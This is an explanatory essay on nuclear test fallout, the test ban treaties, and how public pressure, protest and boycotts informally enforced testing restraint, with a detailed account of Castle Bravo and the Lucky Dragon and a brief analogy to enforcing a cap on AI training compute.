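# Public opinion, fallout and protest as informal enforcement of nuclear testing restraint

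## Nuclear tests, fallout and the treaties that limited them

A nuclear test is the deliberate explosion of a nuclear device for a purpose other than attack. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, at least eight states have carried out more than 2,000 tests since July 1945, on Pacific atolls, in the Nevada desert, on the Kazakh steppe and at dozens of other sites. Only ten have taken place since September 1996, the last in North Korea in 2017, although no treaty in force forbids every kind of test.

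Governments held back partly because testing had become unpopular at home and abroad, and voters, consumers and protesters found ways to punish governments that tested. It is hard to establish how much this pressure achieved, because there were other causes, including the end of the Cold War and the skill that weapon designers had gained in testing underground. Any answer depends on which tests scattered radioactive material over other people, when governments stopped testing, and what the treaties still allowed.

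### What a test is for

States test nuclear weapons to learn whether a warhead design works and how its explosion affects its surroundings. The Arms Control Association classes the overwhelming majority of tests as "weapons development" or "weapons effects". In 1946, for example, the United States exploded a bomb under water in the Marshall Islands to study its effects on naval vessels, and in 1955 it exploded another at a depth of 600 metres to study the effects on submarines, according to the United Nations' *Ending Nuclear Testing*.

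The United Nations also holds that a state needs test explosions to develop its first nuclear weapon and to improve on it substantially, above all to move from fission bombs, which split heavy atoms, to the far more powerful hydrogen bombs, which also fuse light ones. The claim is too strong for first weapons, since South Africa built nuclear weapons without any publicly known test. It is better supported for hydrogen bombs, and it helps explain why a halt to testing met resistance, since a government that stopped gave up a means of improving its arsenal while its rivals might continue.

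Most early tests were atmospheric, meaning that the bomb exploded in the open air after being hung from a balloon, dropped from an aircraft, or placed on a tower, barge or reef. Underground tests take place in a sealed shaft or tunnel. According to *The First Debate Over Downwinders*, on the blog Arms Control Wonk, testing above ground was easier at first, and the harm to health took years to document.

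### How an explosion makes fallout

When a bomb splits uranium or plutonium, the fragments are intensely radioactive. Each kiloton of fission energy (equal to 1,000 tonnes of TNT) produces only about 57 grams of them, but they include more than 300 isotopes, according to *Residual Nuclear Radiation and Fallout*, a chapter of a United States handbook on nuclear weapons. The fragments are vapour in the fireball at first, then condense on solid matter in the cloud as it rises and cools. Fallout is this radioactive material that falls back to the ground, either near the site or, after circling in the upper air, across the world.

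The height of the burst determines how much solid matter the cloud contains. A fireball at the surface draws up soil, and vapour from the bomb settles on grains heavy enough to drop within hours, at the site and downwind. When a bomb explodes high above the ground, there is no soil for the vapour to settle on, so the bomb's remains form very fine particles that rise with the cloud, spread through the atmosphere and sink slowly to earth.

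The United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation, or UNSCEAR, gives a dividing line in *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation* (2000). It treats an explosion as an air burst if the height in metres is at least

55 × Y^0.4

where Y is the yield in kilotons. For a bomb of 20 kilotons, the size of the first one ever tested, that comes to about 180 metres. For a bomb of one megaton, or 1,000 kilotons, it is about 870 metres. UNSCEAR assigns all the debris of an air burst to the wider atmosphere. For a test on the surface it assumes that half of the volatile fission products, such as strontium-90 and caesium-137, come down at the site or within a few thousand kilometres downwind, and that three quarters of the elements with high boiling points, such as zirconium, do the same.

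The handbook's account of the cooling cloud explains why strontium travels further than zirconium. Zirconium condenses early, while the cloud still holds many large grains. Strontium-90 begins as krypton, a gas, and becomes solid only after radioactive decay. By then the large grains have started to fall and mostly small particles remain aloft. Strontium-90 has a half-life of about 29 years, long enough to survive the journey, and the body takes it up as it does calcium.

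Local fallout also reaches the ground sooner than worldwide fallout. As a rule of thumb, the dose rate from a given quantity of fresh fallout drops tenfold for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion. Fallout that delivers 1,000 units of radiation an hour at one hour after the blast delivers 100 at seven hours, ten after two days and one after two weeks. Local fallout lands within the first day, when it is most dangerous. Worldwide fallout loses most of its radioactivity before it lands, and it comes down as invisible particles at low concentrations. It makes nobody ill immediately, and any harm comes from the long-lived substances that remain.

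UNSCEAR has estimated the radiation doses people received from fallout in millisieverts, a unit that weights radiation by its likely harm to the body. About 180,000 people lived in communities within 300 kilometres of the Nevada test site. Over the years of atmospheric testing there, they received an average of 2.8 millisieverts from fallout outside the body, and the most exposed received between 60 and 90. The world average annual dose peaked at 0.11 millisieverts in 1963, the year after atmospheric tests released the most explosive energy, and had fallen below 0.006 by the 1990s. Because so few people lived near the test sites, nearly all of the world's total dose came from the thin global layer of fallout. A small number of people exposed to local fallout had a large grievance that they could trace to a particular explosion, while almost everyone alive had a small and uncertain one from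 global fallout.

An underground test can avoid both, and if the shaft stays sealed, the fallout is negligible by comparison. However, UNSCEAR lists 32 underground tests in Nevada from which radioactive material escaped and contaminated land beyond the site.

### The main dates

- 16 July 1945: the United States exploded the first atomic bomb, at Alamogordo in New Mexico. The Soviet Union followed in August 1949 and Britain in October 1952.
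- 1 March 1954: the United States fired Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb of 15 megatons, at Bikini Atoll, and its fallout contaminated Marshall Islanders, American servicemen and a Japanese fishing crew. A month later Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, became the first statesman to call for a "stand still" on testing, as the United Nations notes.
- November 1958 to September 1961: the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain observed a moratorium, a declared halt that no treaty required. The Arms Control Association counts 116 tests in 1958 and none in 1959. France, which had no part in the halt, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, and 1962 brought 178 tests, the most in any year.
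- 5 August 1963: the same three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow. It took effect on 10 October.
- 1974: France carried out its last atmospheric test and from then on tested only underground, beneath its Pacific atolls. China went on testing in the open air until 1980.
- 1990 to 1992: the Soviet Union tested for the last time in October 1990, Britain in November 1991 and the United States in September 1992. Moscow declared a moratorium in 1991 and Washington in 1992, and France suspended its own tests for three years.
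- June 1995 to January 1996: President Jacques Chirac announced eight more French tests. France carried out six, the last on 27 January 1996, and the next day Chirac declared French testing over, according to the CTBTO's *Fifteenth anniversary of France's last nuclear test*. (The CTBTO is the organisation that runs the monitoring network for the 1996 treaty.)
- 24 September 1996: the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty opened for signature, two months after China's last test. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea did so six times between 2006 and 2017.

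### What the two treaties ban

Article I of the Partial Test Ban Treaty, as reproduced in the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* (1964), forbids any nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water, whether or not it is a weapon test. Anywhere else, which in practice means underground, it forbids an explosion only if it spreads radioactive debris outside the borders of the state responsible. A government could therefore continue testing underground, with no limit on the number or size of the explosions, provided that the debris stayed within its borders.

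The treaty's preamble gives two aims that bear directly on testing: to end all test explosions for all time, and to "put an end to the contamination of man's environment by radioactive substances". The articles do a good deal for the second aim but very little for the first. They also leave enforcement almost entirely to the parties. The treaty creates no inspectorate and sets no penalty, and a party may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests. The treaty binds only its parties, and France and China never joined, so something other than an obligation under it must have pushed their tests underground.

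The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty extends the ban to underground tests. Under Article I, as published by Justice Canada, each party must not carry out any nuclear explosion, whether or not it is a weapon test, and must prevent such explosions anywhere under its control, with no exception for depth or yield. The treaty also provides for monitoring and inspections, which the older treaty lacked. The plan is for 337 facilities around the world to record shock waves in the ground, sound waves in the oceans and very low-frequency sound in the air, and to sample the atmosphere for radioactive particles and gases. About nine in ten of them already send data to Vienna, according to the United Nations. If the data point to a test, a member state may request an on-site inspection, but only once the treaty is in force.

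The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty is not in force because its negotiators set an unusually strict condition. Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* explains that the treaty takes effect 180 days after ratification by all of 44 named states, which took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. Nine of these ratifications are missing, and any one of the nine states can keep the treaty out of force however many others join. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) put the number of ratifying states at 179 after Tonga joined that summer, and noted that the United States and Russia had both threatened in late 2025 to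 resume testing.

### How many tests, and where

Governments published much of the record only in the 1990s, and UNSCEAR used their figures for its official count.

| State | Atmospheric | Underground | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 219 | 908 | 1,127 |
| Soviet Union | 219 | 750 | 969 |
| France | 50 | 160 | 210 |
| United Kingdom | 33 | 24 | 57 |
| China | 22 | 22 | 44 |
| India | 0 | 6 | 6 |
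| Pakistan | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| All | 543 | 1,876 | 2,419 |

The atmospheric column includes the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which were not tests, and 39 safety tests, which had no nuclear yield. The underground column excludes North Korea's six tests, which came later.

Other counts are lower, mainly because they define a single test differently. Governments sometimes exploded several charges at once underground to save money or time, which also made the tests harder to detect from a distance. UNSCEAR counts each charge, while the Arms Control Association counts simultaneous explosions as one test, for a total of 2,056 (528 atmospheric and 1,528 underground). The two sources nearly agree on atmospheric tests. They differ most on Soviet underground tests, of which UNSCEAR counts 750 and the Arms Control Association 496.

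On either count, roughly three quarters of all tests took place underground, and these were mostly much smaller than the atmospheric tests. UNSCEAR estimates that atmospheric tests released 440 of the 530 megatons from all tests, and 25 very large ones accounted for nearly two thirds of that atmospheric yield. The number of tests is therefore a poor measure of the fallout they spread, and a government that moved its programme underground could remove most of the fallout while continuing to test.

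The history of nuclear testing is also relevant to a possible restraint in artificial intelligence, a compute cap, which would limit how much computation a single training run may use. A training run is the computation, lasting weeks or months, that produces an AI model from data. If governments or companies agreed to such a cap, could training runs attract enough public attention to discourage violations?

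## How public pressure can enforce a restraint

Informal enforcement happens when voters, consumers, workers or protesters punish a government or firm for breaking a restraint, without any court or treaty body acting. Voters might turn against a president over a nuclear test, shoppers might avoid the testing country's wine, and dockers might refuse to unload its ships. The restraint need not be law, since people can punish a government for ending a moratorium it was free to end or for ignoring a treaty it never signed.

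Verification is separate from informal enforcement. The instruments that monitor the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty can show that a government exploded a bomb, but that government faces no consequences unless somebody acts on the data. Sanctions by states also differ from informal enforcement, because one government punishes another, as the United States did when it cut aid to India and Pakistan after their 1998 tests. Some cases involve both, as when a government recalls its ambassador because its own voters are furious. How much of that penalty can be attributed to the public depends on whether the government would have acted anyway.

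Protesters who help win a treaty may also help enforce it, but evidence that they did the first does not show that they could have done the second. A campaign for a treaty has to succeed only once, and it can choose a moment when public concern is high. Pressure to keep a government to the treaty has to last, or at least return whenever the government is tempted to break it, perhaps decades later when the campaigners have moved on.

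### From opinion to sanction

Opinion is what people say they favour or oppose when asked, while salience is how much an issue matters to them, unprompted, compared with other issues. A poll might find that 70 per cent of voters oppose nuclear tests even though hardly any would change their vote over one. Pollsters come closer to measuring salience when they ask people to name the country's most important problem without offering a list.

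Worry does not automatically lead to mobilisation, meaning organised action such as a petition, strike or boycott. Everyone who drinks milk benefits if testing stops, whether or not they protested, so each person has a reason to leave protesting to others. This problem was extreme for global fallout because it was spread so thinly. The few people close to the test sites had a much stronger motive to act, but the Marshall Islanders among them had no vote in the United States.

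A sanction is the harm that the public actually inflicts, in lost votes, sales, labour or goodwill. A large march may do little harm if the marchers would never have voted for the government, or if the next election is years off. A boycott can hurt exporters who had no say in the decision to test. And a government may suffer the full harm and still conclude that the test was worth it, so the restraint can fail even when every step of enforcement works.

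All of this depends on attribution, which means tracing a harm to the act and the actor that caused it. Sometimes people can identify the act but not the actor. While several states were testing in the open air, a chemist could show that bombs had put strontium-90 into milk and still have trouble saying whose bombs they were. No doctor could trace a particular case of leukaemia to the tests or to the state responsible.

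### Who notices, and what makes others care

Somebody has to notice a breach before anyone can punish it. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways the United States Congress can watch over government agencies. In a "police patrol", Congress looks for misconduct itself. With "fire alarms", it sets up rules that let citizens and interest groups watch the agencies, and it steps in when one of them complains. Fire alarms take Congress little effort, and the complaints come from people who care about the misconduct.

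Monitoring stations for a test ban resemble the patrol, while a fisherman with burns or a doctor who finds radioactivity in a patient can raise an alarm. The analogy does not extend to the response, because Congress can cut an agency's budget when it hears an alarm, but informal enforcement has no such body. The alarm has to rouse people who have other things to do. No one will raise it if the harm has not yet made anyone ill, or if only insiders know enough to recognise it.

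Lupia and McCubbins (1994) observed in *Learning from Oversight* that some scholars assume expert agencies will systematically mislead the legislators who rely on them, while others assume that oversight is enough to keep the agencies in check. The weapon agencies of the 1950s employed many of the people who understood fallout best, so a public alarm was more credible if scientists outside those agencies could measure the fallout themselves.

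Even a well-founded alarm may go unheeded without a focusing event, a sudden, visible occurrence that draws public attention to a harm. The political scientist John Kingdon, who coined the term in 1984, argued that statistics on a problem often fail to get attention until a crisis or disaster occurs. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) sets out Thomas Birkland's later, stricter definition. The event must be sudden and fairly rare, it must harm or threaten to harm a definable place or community, and the public and policymakers must learn of it at virtually the same time. The timing matters for enforcement because officials who learn first can prepare their account before anyone asks for it.

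Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most such events change which issues dominate debate in their field. They can also lead interest groups to mobilise, with some trying to widen the issue and others trying to contain it. Birkland called them "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand which ones will catch on.

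Attention of this kind does not guarantee a change of policy. DeLeo and colleagues point out that the Exxon Valdez oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, whereas school shootings draw attention but seldom change the law. They also cite research finding that single events rarely led to reform and that accumulated experience contributed more. A sudden event can also weaken attribution even as it raises salience, because officials can present the harm as one that nobody could have foreseen and shift the blame from themselves to chance.

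Health problems usually become known through indicators, figures that accumulate until the trend is hard to ignore. When the figures rise quickly, as in the Ebola epidemic of 2014, they can draw attention much as a disaster does. DeLeo and colleagues compared COVID-19 with earlier outbreaks by counting stories in the *New York Times* and entries in the *Congressional Record* from 1995 to 2020. The pandemic had a profound effect on both, but it did not fit Birkland's definition because experts had expected it and it was neither sudden nor confined to one place. Fallout could arouse people through a sudden event, such as the contamination of a boat, or through indicators, such as strontium-90 readings for milk.

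That attention may not last. In 1972 Anthony Downs described a cycle in which "alarmed discovery" of a problem gives way to declining interest as people see what a solution would require. Birkland was less pessimistic, arguing that an event can leave behind laws and institutions that outlast public interest. If he is right, a restraint that depends on public attention alone is more fragile than one the public has gotten written into law.

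### Which publics a government has to fear

In *Why Comply?* (2005), Xinyuan Dai treated compliance with international agreements as a matter of domestic politics. Keeping an agreement helps some groups at home and hurts others. In Dai's game-theoretic model, the government's decision depends on these groups' electoral leverage and how well informed they are. To punish a breach, a group must know about it and have votes to withhold. Dai illustrated the argument with the European agreements on acid rain, which crosses borders as fallout does.

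Dai argued in *International Institutions and National Policies* that institutions without "carrots and sticks" can still have powerful effects on states by strengthening domestic groups. The Partial Test Ban Treaty was such an institution, with no inspectorate and no penalties. But it set a standard that anyone could apply, because an atmospheric test by a party was plainly a breach.

Domestic pressure can also work against a restraint, since those who lose from compliance mobilise too, as the political science blog Duck of Minerva (2013) noted in a post on a working paper by Stephen Chaudoin. A test ban threatens weapon laboratories, parts of the armed forces and the towns that live off a test site. These groups are small but well organised, and they know far more about the programme than the public does. Democracy does not guarantee compliance either. Some democracies comply with world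 trade agreements better than others, and Rickard (2010) argued in *Democratic differences* that electoral competition, which links democracy to compliance, also explains this variation. Elections favour whichever side has more leverage, which may be the side that wants the test.

Some people whom a government harms have no leverage over it. In *Activists beyond Borders* (1998), Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink described how local activists whose own government blocks them find allies abroad, who press their own governments and international organisations to put pressure on the first government. Scholars call this the boomerang, because the pressure leaves the country and comes back. E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar* lists policy changes at the World Bank and the convention against landmines among the successes of international campaigners in those years. Both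 are cases of making rules, so they are weaker evidence that foreign pressure can hold a government to a rule it would like to break.

Nuclear tests only partly fit the boomerang pattern. Foreigners who ate food contaminated by fallout were victims themselves, so local activists did not need to recruit them. However, they could not vote the testing government out and could put pressure on it only through trade, tourism or alliances.

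Foreign campaigns also may not represent the people they claim to speak for. In *Inverting the Boomerang*, Pallas (2017) described campaigns that international organisations start when they face an obstacle, and then recruit local activists to assist. Pallas found these campaigns substantially less representative of the people in whose name they act, and less accountable to them, than campaigns started by local activists, although observers presume both kinds to be equally legitimate.

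### An illustration with invented numbers

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how these conditions combine. Suppose a government is choosing between a forbidden act, such as an atmospheric test, and the nearest lawful or tolerated substitute, such as an underground test. Let B be the value of the act to the government and S the value of the substitute. Let p be the chance that the public learns of the act and traces it to the government, and L the political loss if it does.

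The act is then worth B − p × L on average, and the substitute is worth S. The government holds back if the substitute is worth more, which is the same as saying that

B − S < p × L

The left side is what the government gives up by holding back. The right side is the loss it can expect the public to impose if it goes ahead.

| Case | B | S | p | L | B − S | p × L | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
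| Good substitute, visible act | 10 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 5 | Restraint |
| Poor substitute | 10 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 5 | Test |
| Act hard to detect or trace | 10 | 8 | 0.2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | Test |
| A rival has already tested | 10 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Test |

With a good substitute, such as the underground shafts available by 1963, the government gives up only 2 by holding back and avoids a loss of 5. With a poor substitute, it would give up 8, so it tests even though the public is just as angry and well informed. If the government can conceal the test, as it might with a small explosion deep underground, the restraint fails even though public opinion hasn't changed. In the remaining case, everyone knows about the test, but L has dropped to 1 because citizens forgive a test made in reply to a rival's. American leaders could hope for this after the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961.

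The value of the substitute, S, strongly affects how large a loss is needed to stop the test. If the loss is certain, anything above 2 is enough when S is 8, but it has to exceed 8 when S is 2. An angry public with a one in five chance of tracing the act deters no better than a nearly indifferent public that is sure to trace it, because the expected loss is 1 in both cases. A company tempted to exceed a compute cap would face a similar calculation, with the largest permitted training run as its substitute and its customers and employees among those who could penalize it.

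The formula leaves out moral conviction, among other things. A leader who thinks it wrong to contaminate other people's food may refuse to test even when p × L is zero, and one who believes that national survival depends on the test may go ahead however large p × L is. The formula also treats L as known, but a leader can only guess at it. If the loss is equally likely to be 1 or 9, the average is still 5 and the formula still predicts restraint, but a president who is convinced that voters will forget will assume a loss of 1 and test.

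The quantities can also change together. A rival's test can raise B, by making the government's own test seem more urgent, while lowering L. Trying to conceal a test lowers p but may raise L if the attempt is discovered. Holding back can also hurt a government politically when the laboratories and their allies are strong, and the inequality has no term for this harm unless it is counted as part of B.

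### Telling enforcement from coincidence

A government that stops testing during a protest may have stopped for reasons unrelated to the protest. Research on treaties has the same problem. States usually honour their commitments to international institutions, but as Duck of Minerva pointed out, this proves little because states are unlikely to join institutions that require things they don't intend to do. Likewise, a government may give up testing because its designers already have the data they need, which lowers B, or because they have found another way to get it, which raises S. The public could then receive credit for a decision in which the government gave up almost nothing.

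Timing is the easiest evidence to collect that public pressure influenced a decision, and the weakest. Pressure can explain a decision only if it rose beforehand, but in a decade full of protest almost every decision follows some protest. Dates are more useful for ruling out an explanation. For example, protests did not determine when a test series ended if the government had set the end date before they began.

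Private records, such as minutes or diaries, are strong evidence of enforcement when they show officials treating public reaction as a reason not to test and then giving up a test that their own experts wanted. Public speeches are much weaker evidence, because a leader who wants a halt for other reasons can use public anger as a pretext, and a leader who has yielded to that anger has good reason to deny it.

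Comparing kinds of tests and governments can also help show whether public pressure led governments to limit testing. If it did, they should have given up the tests that people could see and trace while keeping the ones they could not. A fall in B alone would more likely have reduced testing of every kind. Under public pressure, governments that depended on voters or foreign customers should also have yielded sooner than others with similar military needs. But atmospheric and underground tests differ in expense, secrecy and military usefulness as well as fallout, so a switch from one to the other does not by itself prove that public pressure was the cause.

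Neither a high nor a low number of protests reliably shows how much public pressure restrains testing. A government that expects heavy political losses from a test does not carry it out, so nobody protests, and to an outside observer this looks the same as public indifference. The best evidence comes from times when a government seriously considers or carries out a test, because officials then have to estimate how the public will react, and the public's reaction sometimes shows whether they were right.

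## Castle Bravo and the discovery of fallout by the public

At 6.45 a.m. on 1 March 1954 the United States fired Castle Bravo on the reef at Bikini Atoll. Its designers expected about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had underestimated how much energy a new solid fuel, lithium deuteride, would release, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo* (2014). But in *Castle Bravo* (2013), an official history based on the test organisation's own records, Kunkle and Ristvet found that the designers had calculated that 15 megatons was possible and had radioed this upper limit to the test site on 18 February.

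The planners knew that a bomb exploded on the ground produces more local fallout than one exploded in the air. They had considered dropping some of that spring's bombs from aircraft, and they fired four of the six from barges, partly to reduce local fallout. They fired Bravo on the reef because the scientists wanted detailed measurements of how it worked. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), a collection of declassified documents, reports that the fireball drew up some ten million tons of pulverised coral. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles (about 18,000 square kilometres), according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the bomb. Time's *Measured Fall Out* later reported that survival in an area of that size might have depended on prompt evacuation.

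### Two days on Rongelap

The evacuation came late. Dust began to fall on Rongelap, an inhabited atoll about 200 kilometres east of the explosion, around 10 a.m. Nobody had told the islanders what to do about fallout. According to Brookings, many of them mistook the powder for snow, played in it and ate it. According to Kunkle and Ristvet, however, people guessed that the dust came from the bomb, and Jabwe, the local health practitioner, closed the wells and cisterns on his own initiative.

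At 2.50 p.m. a radiation monitor at an American weather station on nearby Rongerik went off the top of its scale. The men there had no training in reading it. Their commanders doubted the reading because an aircraft tracking the cloud had reported clean air in the area, but the aircraft had changed its route and never passed near Rongerik. Kunkle and Ristvet conclude that by 9 p.m. the commanders knew enough to deduce that both atolls would have to be evacuated. The commanders asked for survey flights first, and the orders for the flights sat in their ship's radio room for about 12 hours.

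An aircraft took the servicemen off Rongerik the next day. A destroyer collected most of the Rongelap islanders on the morning of 3 March, two days after the dust began to fall, and another took the people of Utirik, farther east, on 4 March. Before the evacuation, those on Rongelap had received about 130 roentgens of gamma radiation (more than 1,000 millisieverts), over ten times the highest doses near the Nevada test site. Many were sick on the voyage, and in the following weeks some lost their hair and developed burns where the dust had touched their skin.

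Sources differ on how many people the fallout reached. Kunkle and Ristvet's evacuation record lists 64 islanders from Rongelap, 18 from neighbouring Ailinginae and 154 from Utirik, a total of 236. A later account, *The Bravo Accident*, gives 239. The difference may come from Utirik, where a chief's list included several unborn babies and at least two infants who had just died. Some sources put 31 servicemen on Rongerik, but aircraft evacuated eight men and then twenty, so 28 is almost certainly right. Brookings and Kunkle and Ristvet also give a figure of 665 overexposed islanders. This happens to equal the 236 evacuees plus the 28 servicemen and 401 people on the atoll of Ailuk.

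The task force did not evacuate those 401 people, although two ships were available. It expected them to receive somewhat less than 20 roentgens over their lifetimes, while the limit for its own personnel was 3.9 roentgens. Kunkle and Ristvet think the decision may have been wrong, and suggest that the commanders feared people would die in a hurried evacuation through the surf.

### The Lucky Dragon comes home

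The *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese tuna boat with a crew of 23, was about 140 kilometres east of the explosion. White flakes fell on it for two hours, thickly enough for the men to leave footprints on the deck. Some of the men wrapped samples in paper and kept them. When they reached their home port of Yaizu on 14 March, they had blistered skin and their hair was coming out in clumps, according to Distillations' *Atomic Tuna* (2026). The newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* broke the story, and by 16 March it had appeared in newspapers around the world. The American task force learned from the press coverage that the boat had been there.

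Part of the catch had already gone to market. Yasushi Nishiwaki, a biophysicist in Osaka, took a radiation meter to the city's fish market. A normal fish would have registered 20 or 30 counts a minute, but fish from the boat registered as many as 2,000, and one reportedly reached 60,000. Shoppers stopped buying fish of any kind, and reports that the emperor had given up seafood worsened the panic. Inspectors began to reject tuna above 100 counts a minute, and by December Japan had dumped about a million pounds (450 tonnes) of it.

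The scare ended abruptly at the end of December, when the Japanese government, under American pressure, loosened its standard to 500 counts a minute and stopped inspecting fish. The market recovered, although the historian Toshihiro Higuchi told Distillations that the contamination continued. Consumers had been reacting to the readings, and once inspections stopped, they began buying fish again. The losses from the boycott had fallen on Japanese fishermen and fishmongers rather than on the American government, which had fired the bomb.

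In May 1954 residents of Suginami, a ward of Tokyo, began a petition against hydrogen bombs, with fishmongers and women's groups prominent among them. The campaign spread across the country, and by August 1955 its organisers had counted more than 30 million signatures (the usual figure is about 32 million), over a third of Japan's population. Signing took little effort, so the total is better evidence of public opinion than of any penalty the United States had to fear. Still, volunteers went door to door for more than a year, and few issues could have sustained that effort.

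Aikichi Kuboyama, the boat's radio operator, died on 23 September 1954. The *New York Times* called him the first casualty of the hydrogen bomb, and Brookings attributes his death to acute radiation poisoning. Kunkle and Ristvet dispute this, reporting that he died of complications from a blood infection after at least 73 transfusions of blood and plasma, and that American doctors blamed the treatment. Those doctors had limited access to the patients and worked for the side that stood to pay compensation. Even if they were right, he was in hospital because of the fallout. The Atomic Energy Commission's own medical division had warned in May that some of the crew might not recover.

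In January 1955 the United States paid Japan $2 million for the crew and the fishing industry, without admitting liability. Kuboyama's widow received a separate cheque for a million yen, or about $2,800. The Japanese government had asked for less than the petitioners wanted. In an October note, it had requested only that Washington move its tests as far away as possible or, failing that, make them smaller.

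### What the Atomic Energy Commission said

The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the American weapons programme, at first called the test routine. In *The President's News Conference* of 31 March, Eisenhower (1954) said there had been "some slight interest" in the Pacific tests and handed over to Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman. Strauss (1954), in *Statement by Lewis L. Strauss*, conceded that the yield had been about double the estimate, but denied that the test had ever been out of control. He said the wind had "failed to follow the predictions" and shifted south, carrying the fallout over the islands. He had visited the 236 islanders and said they seemed to him "well and happy".

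The wind explanation annoyed the military forecasters, who thought it made them look incompetent. Their commanders told the commission on 9 April that the winds had differed only slightly from the forecast. Kunkle and Ristvet agree, putting the error at about ten degrees at the altitudes that mattered, well within the normal range. The planners' mistake was to expect most of the debris in the upper part of the cloud to stay aloft, when much of it fell within hours. The excess yield did not cause the disaster by itself either, since a bomb of the predicted size would also have contaminated Rongelap. Strauss's version, which made the planners' misjudgment look like bad luck, survived anyway, and *The Bravo Accident* still blames "an unexpected shift in winds".

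Strauss also said that the *Lucky Dragon* "must have been well within the danger area" that the Navy had marked on its charts. The boat was 23 kilometres outside it according to the National Security Archive, and 40 according to Kunkle and Ristvet. Strauss privately suspected the boat of spying for Moscow, and the American embassy asked the Japanese government about the crew's politics. The government found no Communist connections.

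Evidence gathered by the end of the summer contradicted his assurances about food. He had said that the only contaminated fish were those in the boat's open hold, and that radioactivity carried by ocean currents would become undetectable within 500 miles (800 kilometres). Japanese scientists who surveyed the ocean from mid-May measured more than 7,000 counts a minute per litre of water 560 kilometres from the test site, and lower but still significant levels thousands of kilometres away. They also found that plankton took up radioactive material and passed it along the food chain to tuna. In July an American official told the State Department that a West Coast cannery had found three radioactive tuna from Japan, and the department decided not to tell even its own embassy in Tokyo.

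Secrecy failed largely because scientists outside the American programme had samples of the ash. The commission would not disclose what it contained, so Japanese laboratories analysed it themselves and gave the results to the newspapers. Nishiwaki took the data to Europe, where the physicist Joseph Rotblat used them to work out that much of the bomb's energy had come from a uranium shell, which made the supposedly clean hydrogen bomb very dirty.

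### Nehru's proposal and the American reply

Nehru called for a "standstill agreement" on 2 April, two days after Strauss spoke. He proposed that governments stop test explosions at once, without waiting to agree on an end to making or stockpiling bombs. The proposal separated testing from disarmament, on which the great powers had been deadlocked for years, and gave people alarmed by fallout something specific to demand.

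The Eisenhower administration studied the idea of a testing moratorium. The defence secretary asked the military chiefs for their views on 16 April, and on 30 April he received the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *A Proposal for a Moratorium on Future Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1954), which opposed it. The chiefs judged that the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union in weapon design, and that Moscow could use a halt to catch up and then break the agreement. They accepted that a moratorium might bring political advantages, but thought these would soon pass while the military disadvantages would be "far-reaching".

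Eisenhower felt the political damage, complaining to his National Security Council that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers, and warmongers" (Distillations). On 27 May he presided over a discussion of a moratorium (National Security Council, 1954). The Defense Department opposed it, and the council also had papers from the CIA and the civil defence agency. That summer the administration dropped the idea because it wanted to keep its technical lead and could see no way to enforce a halt. The following February Eisenhower said publicly that the United States had nothing to gain from a test ban separate from general disarmament.

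These records are good evidence that the outcry reached the president and led him to consider a halt to testing, but that it was not enough to bring one about. His advisers saw no adequate substitute for testing hydrogen bombs in the open air, so a halt would have meant giving up a great deal, and they expected the anger to fade.

### Why this test and not earlier ones

A big explosion was not enough to arouse the public. In November 1952 the United States had fired Mike, a 10.4-megaton device, on the surface of another atoll in the Marshall Islands. Kunkle and Ristvet report that it scattered light fallout over much of the central Pacific. The task force had moved the nearest islanders away, and nobody is known to have fallen ill. President-elect Eisenhower learned of the result from a top secret memorandum, according to the *Official History of the USAEC 1950 60*.

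Reporters could interview Bravo's victims in their hospital beds. The test also contaminated a food that most Japanese families ate, so people far from Bikini had reason to worry about their own health. They knew which government was responsible because the United States had announced that it would test in the Pacific that year. Japan also had a free press by then. Until the American occupation ended in April 1952, censors had restricted reporting on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and Japanese scientists could not publish on the effects of the bombs. If the crew had fallen ill two years earlier, the public might not have learned why.

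It is harder to say how much of the anger was about fallout. At the press conference where he blamed the wind, Strauss told reporters that a hydrogen bomb could destroy any city, and this alarmed many Americans more than the contaminated fish did. In Japan, the fishermen's illness revived memories of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. People who signed a petition against hydrogen bombs may have objected to contaminated food, the prospect of nuclear war, or both, and the number of signatures does not distinguish between these motives.

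### The people who were heard least

The fishermen may have received higher individual doses than the islanders, since later research put the fishermen's at about 290 roentgens. But there were ten times as many Marshallese, and many lost their homes as well as their health. The world paid more attention to the *Lucky Dragon*, partly because the public and policymakers learned about it at the same time, a condition Birkland sets for focusing events. But American officials had known about the islanders since 2 March and had taken them to a naval base, where the government controlled their medical care and most of the news about them. In mid-March newspapers printed a marine's letters home describing burned islanders, and the commission denied that anyone had been hurt.

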